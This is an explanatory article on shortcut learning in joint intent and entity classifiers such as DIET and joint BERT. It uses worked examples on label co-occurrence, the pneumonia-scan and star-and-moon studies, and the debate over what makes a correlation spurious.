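# Shortcut learning from correlated labels in joint intent and entity classifiers

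## Intents, entities and classifiers trained on both

A task-oriented dialogue system is software that carries out requests made in ordinary language, such as to set an alarm, book a flight or start a game. To act on a request, the system has to identify the intent and the entities. The intent is a single label for what the whole utterance asks for. The entities are the stretches of words that give the details, each with its own label. Developers often train one model to find both.

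Certain intents and entities tend to occur together. People who ask for an alarm usually name a time, and people who ask for a game usually name the game. A model trained on both kinds of label from the same examples can learn these pairings, which often helps. But they can also become a shortcut, a rule that works on requests like the training examples and fails when the pairings change.

### Labelling one utterance

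*DIET* (Bunk, Varshneya and colleagues, 2020) introduced a classifier for the dialogue software company Rasa and illustrated it with the request "play ping pong". The request's intent is play_game, and its only entity has the type game_name and the value "ping pong". In "play chess", the entity type would be the same, but the value would be "chess". Many papers write "slot" instead of "entity", and *A Survey of Intent Classification and Slot-Filling Datasets for Task-Oriented Dialog* (Larson and Leach, 2022) treats the two words as interchangeable.

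An entity can run over several words, so the usual way to mark one is to give every word a tag:

| Word | play | ping | pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | O | B-game_name | I-game_name |

B marks the first word of an entity, I marks any later word in it, and O marks a word outside any entity. The B tag distinguishes adjacent entities of the same type. Without it, the tags for "chess ping pong" would not show whether the user had named one game or two.

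Predicting the intent is sentence classification, in which the model gives each utterance one label from a fixed list. Predicting the entities is sequence labelling, in which it gives every word a tag. According to *A survey of joint intent detection and slot-filling models* (Weld, Huang and colleagues, 2021), early researchers handled the two tasks separately or one after the other, and the first papers on doing both at once date from 2008 and 2009.

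### Scoring the labels

Intent classification is usually scored by accuracy, the share of utterances given the right intent. Accuracy isn't enough for entities, because a model can miss an entity or mark one that isn't there. In a made-up test set of ten utterances containing twelve entities, a model marks ten entities and gets nine right.

- **Precision** is the share of marked entities that are right: 9/10 = 0.90.
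- **Recall** is the share of real entities that the model found: 9/12 = 0.75.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.90 × 0.75 / (0.90 + 0.75) = 0.82.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two, so a model that marks entities everywhere gets perfect recall but a poor F1.

Papers differ in when they count a predicted entity as correct. Bastianelli, Vanzo and colleagues (2020) describe the strict rule in *SLURP*, under which both the type and the exact words must match. Bunk and colleagues accept any overlap in the words on their main dataset, as long as the type matches. A model that tagged only "pong" as a game_name would fail under the first rule and pass under the second, so F1 scores from different papers are not always comparable.

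Whole-utterance accuracy, also called semantic frame accuracy, overall accuracy or exact match accuracy, is the share of utterances in which the intent and every slot are right. It depends partly on whether the intent and entity mistakes fall in the same utterances. Suppose the entity mistakes above fall in three of the ten utterances, and the model also gets one intent wrong. Whole-utterance accuracy is 70% if the wrong intent is in one of those three utterances and 60% if it is in a fourth, although intent accuracy and F1 are the same in both cases.

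### One encoder, two predictions

Separate training means one model per task. Joint training means one model for both, and in a neural network that usually involves a shared encoder: layers that turn the words into vectors (lists of numbers), which both predictors then read. Chen, Zhuo and Wang (2019), in *BERT for Joint Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, built a simple version on top of BERT, a language model whose earlier training text came from books and Wikipedia. It works like this:

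1. The encoder takes in the utterance, with a special marker in front, and computes one vector for the marker and one for each word. Every vector carries information about the whole utterance as well as its own word.
2. A small classifier takes the marker's vector and gives each possible intent a probability.
3. Another small classifier takes each word's vector and gives each possible tag a probability.
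4. During training, an algorithm compares both sets of probabilities with the correct labels, then adjusts the two classifiers and the encoder to reduce the total error.

Chen and colleagues set out to maximise the probability of the correct labels given the words, which they write as a product:

P(intent, tags | words) = P(intent | words) × P(tag 1 | words) × … × P(tag N | words)

The negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the sum is the loss that training minimises:

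L = L_intent + L_entity

Other models change the training loss slightly. Bunk and colleagues add a third term, for predicting words masked during training, and let developers switch any term off. In *Enhancing Joint Multiple Intent Detection and Slot Filling with Global Intent-Slot Co-occurrence*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2022) give the intent term a weight of 0.7 or 0.8, depending on the dataset, and the slot term the remainder.

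No factor in the product depends on both the intent and the tags, so the two predictions are independent given the words, and the intent classifier receives nothing from the tagger. The shared encoder connects them. *Attention-Based Recurrent Neural Network Models for Joint Intent Detection and Slot Filling* (Liu and Lane, 2016) describes how errors from both tasks flow back into the same encoder during training, and the same is true of the BERT version. If the encoder learns to represent "this word is the name of a game" because this helps with tagging, the intent classifier can use that information too. This is one way a joint model can use one label to predict the other without receiving the first as input. Some later models also add a direct connection between the two classifiers.

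### The case for joint training

Goo, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Slot-Gated Modeling for Joint Slot Filling and Intent Prediction*, give the two standard reasons for joint training. The first is that errors carry over in a pipeline, where one model's output feeds the next. If a pipeline predicts the intent first and mistakes "play ping pong" for a request for music, the tagger then looks for a song, so the first error leads to a second. A joint model predicts both intent and entities from the words, so neither prediction depends on the other being correct.

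Not passing errors from one model to the next is an advantage of joint models over pipelines only, because two separate models that run side by side do not pass errors to each other either. Weld and colleagues list a more modest advantage over side-by-side models, which is that developers have only one model to train and tune.

The second reason is that each task can inform the other. Liu, Eshghi and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Natural Language Understanding Services for building Conversational Agents*, point out that a request to set an alarm should include a time. They also found utterances whose words alone are ambiguous. In "play space invaders please", "space invaders" could be a game or a song, and knowing the intent would resolve which. They therefore expected joint models to do better, but they could not test this because Rasa's software treated the tasks independently in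 2018 and they could not establish what the commercial services did. When Bunk and colleagues later compared joint and separate training on Rasa's new classifier, joint training improved entity recognition and slightly worsened intent classification.

Earlier measurements had favoured joint training on both tasks, though by small margins. On flight enquiries from the ATIS dataset, one of Liu and Lane's models had an intent error rate of 2.35% without joint training and 1.79% with it, while slot F1 rose from 95.75 to 95.98. On SNIPS, a set of requests to a voice assistant, Chen and colleagues saw intent accuracy rise from 98.0% to 98.6% and slot F1 from 95.8 to 97.0. The intent gains amount to only about five of the 893 test utterances in ATIS and four of the 700 in SNIPS.

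Both test sets also resemble the models' training data, so neither result shows how joint training would perform on different requests. Weld and colleagues warn that joint models may not generalise well to unseen data, but they attribute this to the many ways people can phrase the same intent, not to correlations between labels.

### Co-occurrence runs in two directions

To say how tightly an intent and an entity type go together, one can count utterances. Song and colleagues divide the number of times two labels occur together by the number of times the first occurs. Swapping the labels changes the denominator, so there are two measures:

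P(entity type | intent) = utterances with both / utterances with the intent

P(intent | entity type) = utterances with both / utterances with the entity type

The two can be far apart. Here is an invented training set of 800 utterances:

| Intent | Utterances | With game_name | With date | With alarm_type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| play_game | 100 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| calendar_set | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
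| weather_query | 300 | 0 | 210 | 0 |
| alarm_set | 300 | 0 | 150 | 15 |
| All | 800 | 90 | 450 | 15 |

P(game_name | play_game) and P(date | calendar_set) are both 90/100, or 0.90, so the intent predicts the entity equally well in the two pairs. The entity predicts the intent much better in the first pair. P(play_game | game_name) is 90/90, or 1.00, while P(calendar_set | date) is only 90/450, or 0.20, because people mention dates for many reasons. The pair of alarm_set and alarm_type has the opposite imbalance to calendar_set and date, since few alarm requests name a type of alarm (0.05), but every utterance that does is an alarm request (1.00).

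The relevant measure depends on whether a model guesses the intent from the entity or the entity from the intent. A date is weak evidence for calendar_set, but every example with a game_name in this training set is labelled play_game, so training never penalises a model for relying on that correlation. Yet "who invented ping pong?" names a game without asking to play it.

The real play_game figures show a similar asymmetry. Bunk and colleagues report that game_name occurs only with play_game in the NLU-Benchmark, which Liu and colleagues collected, so P(play_game | game_name) is 1. They also write that almost every play_game utterance contains a game_name. This is hard to reconcile with the counts that Liu and colleagues published for one of their training sets, which has 175 play_game utterances and 133 game_name labels. Even if no utterance named two games, P(game_name | play_game) in that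 set could be at most 133/175, or 76%.

Some of this pairing probably comes from how Liu and colleagues collected the data. They asked crowd workers questions written for a particular intent ("How would you ask your PDA to schedule a meeting with someone?"). They also offered a list of suggested entities to go with the answers, which people using a real assistant don't have.

### The datasets

Five datasets supply most of the evidence on joint classifiers and label pairings.

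ATIS consists of early-1990s transcripts of spoken enquiries about flights. Goo and colleagues found that one intent, the plain flight request, accounts for about 74% of its training data. SNIPS has only seven intents, roughly equal in size, and Larson and Leach note that some of its slots appear with several intents.

The NLU-Benchmark contains 25,716 typed requests to a home robot, with 64 intents and 54 entity types. For SLURP, its spoken counterpart, Bastianelli and colleagues collected about 72,000 recordings of people reading the requests aloud. They also split each intent into a scenario, such as calendar, and an action, such as creating an entry.

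*MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) differs in containing whole conversations. It has 10,438 written dialogues between people playing a tourist and a clerk, across seven domains such as hotels, restaurants and trains. Its labels record the slots and values that the user has specified so far and what each turn does, such as informing or requesting.

### Small classifiers and large language models

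Small trained classifiers are not obsolete, even though large language models can now find intents and slots from a prompt that lists the possible labels, with no training examples from the developer. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared the two approaches on intents, using a trained classifier built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. On ATIS, the classifier scored 95.9% and the language model 84.1%, partly because ATIS has odd compound intents, such as flight plus airfare, that are hard to infer from a list. On CLINC150, which has 150 intents, they scored 89.1% and 88.5%, a statistical tie. The classifier typically answered in 2.4 milliseconds and the language model in 981.

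The language model was much more flexible than the classifier. Rodrigues and Vas trained a classifier on 75 of the CLINC150 intents and tested it on the other 75, where it scored zero because it could not output a label outside its training set. The language model scored about 94% on both halves. A larger language model might well close the gap on ATIS. The comparison does not cover slots.

*Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (Chen, Yang and Hayou, 2026) describes systems that combine a light classifier with a language model, using the classifier for easy requests and the language model for ambiguous ones. Rana, Hacioglu and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Slot Filling in the Age of LLMs for Dialogue Systems*, used a large model to label slots in call-centre transcripts and then trained a smaller model on those labels, which raised the smaller model's average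 F1 from 0.52 to 0.77 on the company's own data. Researchers also still build the older kind of joint model, such as the one in *A Generative Model for Joint Multiple Intent Detection and Slot Filling* (2026), which is based on BART, a pre-trained sequence-to-sequence model.

Whether a model learns to associate two labels depends more on its training data than on its size. A language model given only a list of labels cannot learn from it how often play_game and game_name occur together in a developer's examples. Once the developer trains it on those examples, it can learn the association, as a small classifier can.

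## What shortcut learning is and why ordinary tests miss it

Relying on pairings between labels is one case of a general problem that researchers call shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. Their framework brings together failures that researchers had studied under separate names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to answer questions but was reacting to the faces of the people asking them.)

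### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the problem with small images, each containing a star or a moon. In the training images, stars appear only in the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would label all of these images correctly:

- go by the object's shape
- count the white pixels, since the stars are larger than the moons
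- go by the object's location

Most people would tell the stars from the moons by shape. The researchers trained a simple neural network with three fully connected layers. It did well on new images with the same arrangement of stars and moons, but no better than guessing on images where location no longer matched the class. Moving a star doesn't change its shape or size, so the network must have been relying on location.

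Nothing in the training images marks shape as the right feature, and a rule based on location gets the same score. A network's design partly determines which rule it learns. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over the image, could not have taken this particular shortcut.

### Four nested sets of rules

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four sets, each contained in the one before:

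1. **All possible rules.** Most are useless. "Call it a star if there is a white pixel" fails because every image has white pixels.
2. **Rules that fit the training data.** Some of these only memorise the training images and fail on new ones of the same kind, which is called overfitting.
3. **Rules that also pass an in-distribution test**, meaning a test on new examples drawn in the same way as the training examples. Shape, size and location all pass.
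4. **The intended rule**, which also passes out-of-distribution tests, whose examples differ systematically from the training examples. Here it is shape.

A shortcut belongs to the third set but not the fourth. The model has learned something that carries over to new examples, but it isn't what the developers wanted. This is why an in-distribution test catches overfitting but misses shortcuts.

### Where shortcuts come from

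Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two sources. One is an opportunity in the data. Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a model can recognize cows by the grass, and then it misses a cow on a beach. Collecting more photographs doesn't remove the opportunity if most of them still show cows on grass.

The other source is how the learner combines features. A classifier only has to separate the classes in its training data, so it can ignore most of what defines an object. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, standard networks label a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant. The usual training methods encourage this because they favour simple functions, and the most common loss drives little further learning once a network has found one good predictor. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a taxonomy from 2024, adds that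 models tend to learn a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the irrelevant ones.

In a joint classifier, pairings between intents and entity types supply the opportunity, and the shared encoder makes it easier to take.

### Pneumonia scans from three hospital systems

Chest scans provide a real example, backed by an experiment. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 scans from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and an Indiana hospital network. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans but only 1.2% of the NIH scans.

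AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test set, ranking the scans only by which hospital they came from gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on scans from both hospitals reached 0.931 on that test set but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

That drop could have had other causes, so Zech and colleagues varied the link between hospital and disease themselves. They built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two places, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but changing how the cases were divided:

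| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new scans from the same two places | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The better the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on the ordinary test and the worse it did elsewhere. Choosing among the three networks by the ordinary test would have meant picking the one that did worst in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 scans there showed pneumonia. Still, the gap between the two tests was statistically significant in both unbalanced cases and absent in the balanced one.

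Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital a scan came from. It was right on more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH scans, and one of the many clues it used was a metal token that technicians place on the patient. Later accounts often say that the pneumonia network learned to spot this token, but the evidence comes from the hospital network. That result shows that a network can identify the hospital from a scan. The evidence that the pneumonia networks used this information comes from the experiment with varied pneumonia rates.

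### Why a random split cannot separate the rules

The usual way to test a classifier is to divide one collection of examples at random into a training set and a test set. This fails to expose shortcuts for a simple reason, which an invented two-class task can illustrate:

1. In the whole collection, some incidental pattern points to the right class in 98% of examples.
2. A random split leaves the pattern at about 98% in both the training set and the test set.
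3. A model that always follows the pattern is right whenever the pattern holds, so it scores about 98% on the test.
4. A model that follows the intended rule scores 97%, because some examples are ambiguous and some labels are wrong. The test ranks it below the shortcut.
5. In use, the pattern holds only 60% of the time. The first model drops to 60%, while the second stays at about 97%.

The shortcut's accuracy is the share of test examples in which the pattern holds, and a random split keeps that share about the same. Repeating the split or enlarging the test set only measures the share more precisely. If the pattern holds in 98% of the data, a test set of 1,000 examples still contains about 20 exceptions that someone could score separately. But if every utterance with a game_name is labelled play_game, there are no exceptions to score, and no random test set taken from the same data can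 show whether a model relies on the pairing.

An out-of-distribution test changes the share, but a low score on one doesn't prove that a model took a shortcut, since the new data can also be harder or follow different labelling rules. Geirhos and colleagues ask for a clear shift in the data and a well-defined intended answer. The star and moon images meet both conditions, and the result is easy to interpret because the researchers knew exactly what they had changed.

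### How words become cues

In language, the shortcut can be a single word. Many of the best-known cases come from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The crowd workers who wrote the second sentences often used words such as "not" and "never" when they needed a contradiction, so a model can predict "contradiction" from the word "not" without comparing the sentences.

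To find such words, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, use local mutual information (LMI), which scores how strongly a word w goes with a label y:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Here p(w, y) is the share of all word occurrences in the training set that are the word w in an example labelled y. The logarithm compares how common the label is when the word is present, p(y | w), with how common it is overall, p(y). Suppose a training set has 10,000 word occurrences, a third of them in examples labelled "contradiction". For three words, using natural logarithms:

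| Word | Occurrences | In contradictions | p(w, y) | Share in contradictions | LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 200 | 160 | 0.0160 | 0.80 | 0.0140 |
| volcano | 5 | 5 | 0.0005 | 1.00 | 0.0005 |
| the | 600 | 200 | 0.0200 | 0.33 | 0 |

For "not", LMI is 0.016 × log(0.80 / 0.333) = 0.0140. "Volcano" is a more reliable sign of a contradiction, but it is so rare that its LMI is about 25 times lower. "The" is common but does not help predict the label. LMI is high for words that are both frequent and unevenly spread across labels, and these words can reduce a model's training loss the most. The same calculation works with an entity type in place of the word and an intent as the label.

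Du and colleagues then checked which words most influenced a BERT model's predictions. In 25.3% of the inference examples, the most influential word was among the top 5% by LMI. This is suggestive, but that top 5% is mostly very common words, so a word picked at random would often fall in it too.

Their planted shortcut is much stronger evidence. They put a straight quotation mark before the second sentence in 10% of the entailment training examples. The resulting model scored 81.96% on the ordinary, unmarked validation set, compared with 82.37% for a model trained without the marks. When they added the mark to every example in a harder test set, the model labelled them all "entailment", so it got every non-entailment example wrong.

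The mark was rare among entailment examples, but almost all the training examples that contained it were labeled entailment. Even a rare cue can determine a prediction when it is this closely tied to one label. The invented alarm_type label in the previous section has the same imbalance.

### Fake-news and sarcasm detectors on unfamiliar datasets

*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, July 2026) examines patterns that occurred naturally in its datasets. Haroon trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, to detect fake news in Urdu, fake news in English, and sarcasm or irony in English. Each task had two datasets from different sources. Haroon tested each model on held-out examples from the dataset it was trained on and then, with no further training, on the other dataset for that task.

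| Trained on | Accuracy on the same dataset | Tested on | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind (Urdu news) | 92.9% | Notri-Fact | 50.1% |
| Notri-Fact (Urdu news) | 95.3% | Ax-to-Grind | 77.3% |
| WELFake (English news) | 98.8% | ISOT | 50.0% |
| ISOT (English news) | 100% | WELFake | 50.1% |
| Sarcasm Corpus V2 (forum posts) | 78.7% | TweetEval Irony | 64.0% |

The table leaves out the sixth pairing, from tweets to forum posts. Haroon describes it in one place as a repeated collapse and in another as a run that didn't finish because of a technical error.

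Haroon's main figure for the first row, a macro F1 of 0.005, can't be right. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The model labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 Notri-Fact articles fake, and about half of them were, so its F1 for fake news was about 0.67. 0.005 fits the F1 for real news alone, and the macro F1 would be about 0.34. The model still failed completely, since it gave nearly every article the same label.

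The model called nearly everything in Notri-Fact fake, which Haroon attributes to article length. Fake articles in Ax-to-Grind average 117 words and real ones 35, while both kinds average 160 to 170 words in Notri-Fact. A model that had learned to treat long articles as fake would therefore label nearly all of Notri-Fact fake.

That explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it. When Haroon cut all Ax-to-Grind articles to 50 words and retrained the model, F1 on that dataset fell only from 0.929 to 0.922, so the model did not need the full difference in length to do well. Some of the difference remained after the cut, because many real articles are shorter than 50 words. It would have been more informative to take the model trained on shortened articles and test it on Notri-Fact, but Haroon doesn't list this among the 13 experiments.

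Length is an even weaker explanation for the English failures. The model's input was limited to the first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each article, while WELFake articles average 1,127, so most of the difference in length was cut off. For ISOT, Haroon suggests the model learned to recognise a publisher, since all the real news in that dataset comes from Reuters. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies also scored 100% on ISOT, which fits this idea. The table is good evidence that a high score on one dataset may not carry over to another, but much weaker evidence about which shortcut is responsible.

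### When a correlation counts as spurious

Researchers disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that it depends only on the kind of problem, and that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but reviewers also negate it or use it sarcastically, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. In an ideal test with two labels, each label would therefore be equally likely given any one word.

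They also show why real datasets miss this ideal. Suppose people who collect reviews discard a negative review containing "amazing" with probability r and draw another. The probability that a review containing the word is positive becomes 1 / (2 − r), which is 0.5 when r = 0 and 0.67 when r = 0.5. Collecting more reviews in the same way doesn't change this probability, but it makes the bias easier to detect.

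Eisenstein (2022) replies in *Informativeness and Invariance* with the example "the pizza was amazing". If the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, "pizza" and "amazing" will both correlate with positive reviews, perhaps equally strongly. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. It is also easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine reviewers who ordinarily use "amazing" to mean "bad".

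Eisenstein also shows that a word can matter without being correlated with the label. If reviewers wrote "is delicious" and "isn't delicious" equally often, "delicious" alone would not predict the sentiment, but swapping it for "disappointing" would still reverse the meaning. Identifying spurious correlations therefore requires knowledge of the task, because measuring correlation alone isn't enough. For the same reason, a high value of P(intent | entity type) shows that a shortcut is available but doesn't show that the pairing is spurious.

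The strength of a correlation also doesn't determine whether it is spurious. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that even a perfect correlation can be spurious if the feature is irrelevant to the intended task. Its running example is sorting photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. If every waterbird in a dataset were on water, the background would predict the label perfectly, but a landbird photographed in front of a lake would still be a landbird. The background would be the relevant feature if the task were to sort birds by where they were photographed.

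The same taxonomy separates correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Waterbirds do spend more time on water, but a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of sampling. Intents and entities can be correlated because of what people usually ask for or because of the entities suggested to crowd workers.

Defining a spurious correlation as one that breaks down on new data would miss a case that Zech and colleagues describe. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. That correlation might hold in every hospital, but the network would be little use in an emergency department, where patients don't have the tube yet.

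Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how researchers use the term "spurious correlation". Of the 287 papers they reviewed, 44% objected to correlations that don't generalise, 36% to ones irrelevant to the task, 28% to harmful ones and 18% to ones a person wouldn't use. Some papers gave several reasons, and only 4% used the definition from statistics, a correlation that isn't causal. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data itself and more often reflects what developers or users want. They also complain that papers seldom specify which new data a correlation should generalise to, even though no correlation holds in all conceivable data.

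The relative view is more convincing. Even Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on "amazing" is useful for just sorting film reviews, so their stricter standard applies to tests of whether a machine understands language. In dialogue systems, the same pairing of labels can be safe in one product and a shortcut in another, depending on what each product's users say.

### Shortcuts in large language models

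Larger models seem to depend less on shortcuts, but the clearest comparisons are old. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reviewed work mostly on models with fewer than a billion parameters, small by current standards. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa consistently generalised better than the smaller ones and lost less accuracy on out-of-distribution tests.

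Recent papers still report shortcuts in much larger models. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) lists reliance on overlapping words in question answering, reliance on text length in classification, and sensitivity to position and formatting in instruction following. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites experiments on arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols, in which models relied on learned associations instead of reasoning abstractly. Some researchers now use language models to look for shortcuts in other classifiers. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model proposes surface patterns in the training text and writes a true-or-false check for each.

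Large language models may also have seen the test questions during training. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* cites a 2024 comparison in which models did better on public mathematics benchmarks than on equivalent unpublished questions. This contamination is different from shortcut learning, but it inflates scores in much the same way. The paper also reports large gains in accuracy after researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic causal problems, and notes that nobody had checked whether those gains came from better reasoning or from shortcuts in the synthetic data.

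## Joint against separate training in the DIET classifier

DIET is the best-known joint classifier that may rely on pairings between intents and entities. Bunk and colleagues found that joint training raised its entity score by about three and a half points and lowered its intent score by less than one. They thought the pairings were probably the reason for the entity gain, but they didn't test this.

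### How DIET works

DIET stands for Dual Intent and Entity Transformer. It processes an utterance in four steps:

1. It splits the utterance into words or pieces of words and adds a special marker at the end, which represents the whole utterance.
2. It describes each piece with two kinds of features. Sparse features record which word it is and which strings of up to five characters it contains. Dense features are vectors from a model with earlier training on other text. The options include GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector, BERT, and ConveRT, a sentence encoder trained on Reddit conversations.
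3. Fully connected layers combine the two kinds of features into one vector of 256 numbers for each piece.
4. A transformer with two layers updates every vector with information from the others, so the vector for "chess" can also reflect the word "play" before it.

The entity tagger is a conditional random field that takes the word vectors from the transformer and scores whole sequences of tags instead of choosing each tag separately. It adds up a score for each word's tag and a score for each step from one tag to the next, so it can learn that I-game_name rarely follows O. Its loss, L_entity, is the negative logarithm of the probability the tagger gives to the correct sequence.

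The intent classifier takes the marker's vector. It converts that vector and every intent label into vectors of 20 numbers, then measures the similarity S between the marker and each label by their dot product. The most similar label is the predicted intent. The loss for one utterance is:

L_intent = −S⁺ + log( e^S⁺ + Σ e^S⁻ )

Here S⁺ is the similarity to the correct intent, and the sum runs over the similarities S⁻ to a sample of wrong ones. Suppose the marker for "play ping pong" has a similarity of 3 to the correct intent, play_game, 1 to play_music and 0 to alarm_set. The loss is −3 + log(20.1 + 2.7 + 1) = 0.17. If the similarities to play_game and play_music were swapped, the loss would be 2.17.

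The third part of the loss comes from a word-guessing exercise. DIET picks 15% of the words and word pieces at random, hides or replaces most of them, and learns to predict the originals. Bunk and colleagues hoped this would teach the model more general features of the text. The total is a plain sum:

L = L_intent + L_entity + L_mask

Rasa's *Introducing DIET* (2020), the announcement of the classifier, notes that developers can turn off intent classification and train DIET only to extract entities.

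As in the joint BERT model, neither predictor receives the other's output, so whatever the tagger gains from the intent labels must come through the shared layers.

### The comparison on the NLU-Benchmark

Bunk and colleagues compared joint and separate training on a reduced version of the NLU-Benchmark. Liu and colleagues had made this version because one commercial service accepted at most 10,000 training examples. It has about 190 utterances for most intents and fewer for the rest, and comes in ten folds, each with 9,960 training utterances and 1,076 test utterances. Bunk and colleagues trained a new model on each fold and averaged the ten scores.

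The best joint model in the DIET paper combined sparse features with ConveRT and left out the masking loss, so it trained on only the intent and entity losses.

| Training | Intent F1 | Entity precision | Entity recall | Entity F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 90.90 ± 0.19 | 83.32 ± 1.51 | 81.85 ± 1.87 | 82.57 ± 1.41 |
| Joint | 90.18 ± 0.53 | 85.95 ± 1.42 | 86.13 ± 0.99 | 86.04 ± 1.01 |

Every utterance has one correct intent and gets one prediction, so intent F1 equals accuracy here. The drop of 0.72 points is about eight utterances per test fold. The first test fold contains 880 entities, according to the counts Liu and colleagues published, so the gain in recall means the joint model found about 38 more.

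Bunk and colleagues don't define the ± figures, but they are probably standard deviations across the folds. If so, the entity gain is about six standard errors. The folds share many training utterances, so this figure overstates the certainty, but the gain is still unlikely to be due to chance. The intent loss is harder to judge because the intent-only model's spread of 0.19 is oddly small. The 14 joint models that Bunk and colleagues tested had spreads between 0.53 and 1.09.

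The lenient scoring rule on this dataset gave no extra credit for marking an entity's exact words, so the joint model's gain on entities must have come from finding more of them, choosing better types, or both.

### "Play chess" and "buy a chess set"

Bunk and colleagues inspected the dataset and wrote that the entity result was "likely" due to strong correlations between intents and entities. Their example was the entity game_name, which occurs only with the intent play_game.

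An invented example shows how such a pairing could help. Chess is a game and also a musical, so a tagger that goes only by the words "play chess" might be torn between game_name and song_name. Knowing that the intent is play_game would settle the matter. If the words and the intent are independent once the label is fixed, Bayes' rule gives:

P(label | words, intent) ∝ P(label | words) × P(intent | label)

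In the training data for this example, game_name occurs only with play_game. Trained models seldom give a probability of exactly zero, so the example uses P(play_game | game_name) = 0.99 instead of 1.

| Label for "chess" in "play chess" | From the words alone | P(play_game given label) | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| game_name | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.396 | 97% |
| song_name | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 2% |
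| no entity | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 | under 1% |

The words slightly favoured the song, but the intent makes the game almost certain.

Suppose the same assistant also takes shop orders, under the intent buy_item. A customer asks it to "buy a chess set", and the developer wants "chess" tagged as a game_name so that the shop can find the right product. The words alone make it clear that "chess" means the game, since "set" rules out the musical. But none of the buy_item examples in the training data mention a game.

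| Label for "chess" in "buy a chess set" | From the words alone | P(buy_item given label) | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| game_name | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 29% |
| no entity | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 71% |

The tagger now misses the game even though it has the right intent. The words favoured the right label, but the rule that helped with "play chess" outweighed them.

The pairing can mislead the intent classifier too. Suppose the words of the second request give buy_item a probability of 0.80 and play_game 0.20, and the model has also labelled "chess" as a game_name. If it has learned that 90% of play_game requests contain a game_name but only 1% of buy_item requests do, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.180 for play_game and 0.008 for buy_item. The model then assigns play_game a probability of about 96%.

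DIET doesn't perform these multiplications, though its shared layers could learn something with a similar effect. The gain that Bunk and colleagues measured is relevant only to the first kind of influence, from intents to entities. Intent accuracy fell, so their scores give no evidence that entity labels helped with intents.

### What the intent labels could add

Both versions of DIET work from the same words, so it isn't obvious why the intent labels should help. If "with me" in "play chess with me" suggests a game, a separately trained tagger can use that clue too. With unlimited training data and a large enough model, it could learn to predict the tags as well as the words allow, and the intent labels would add nothing.

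But the data is limited. In the first training fold, at least 42 requests to play a game don't name one. A tagger trained alone gets only O tags from these utterances, but in joint training the encoder also learns from them which phrases people use when they want a game. The intent labels group "with me", "against me" and "a round of" directly, whereas a separate tagger would have to learn from the tags alone that these phrases have something in common.

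The tagger could use this information sensibly or as a shortcut. If it uses the intent only when the words are ambiguous about the entity type, it will still tag "chess" as a game in a purchase request, but if it has learned to tag games only in play_game requests, it will miss "chess" there.

Separate training does not rule out the shortcut, because removing the intent labels leaves the same patterns in the wording. If most game names in the training data follow the word "play", a tagger trained alone can still learn to depend on that word and miss "chess" in "buy a chess set".

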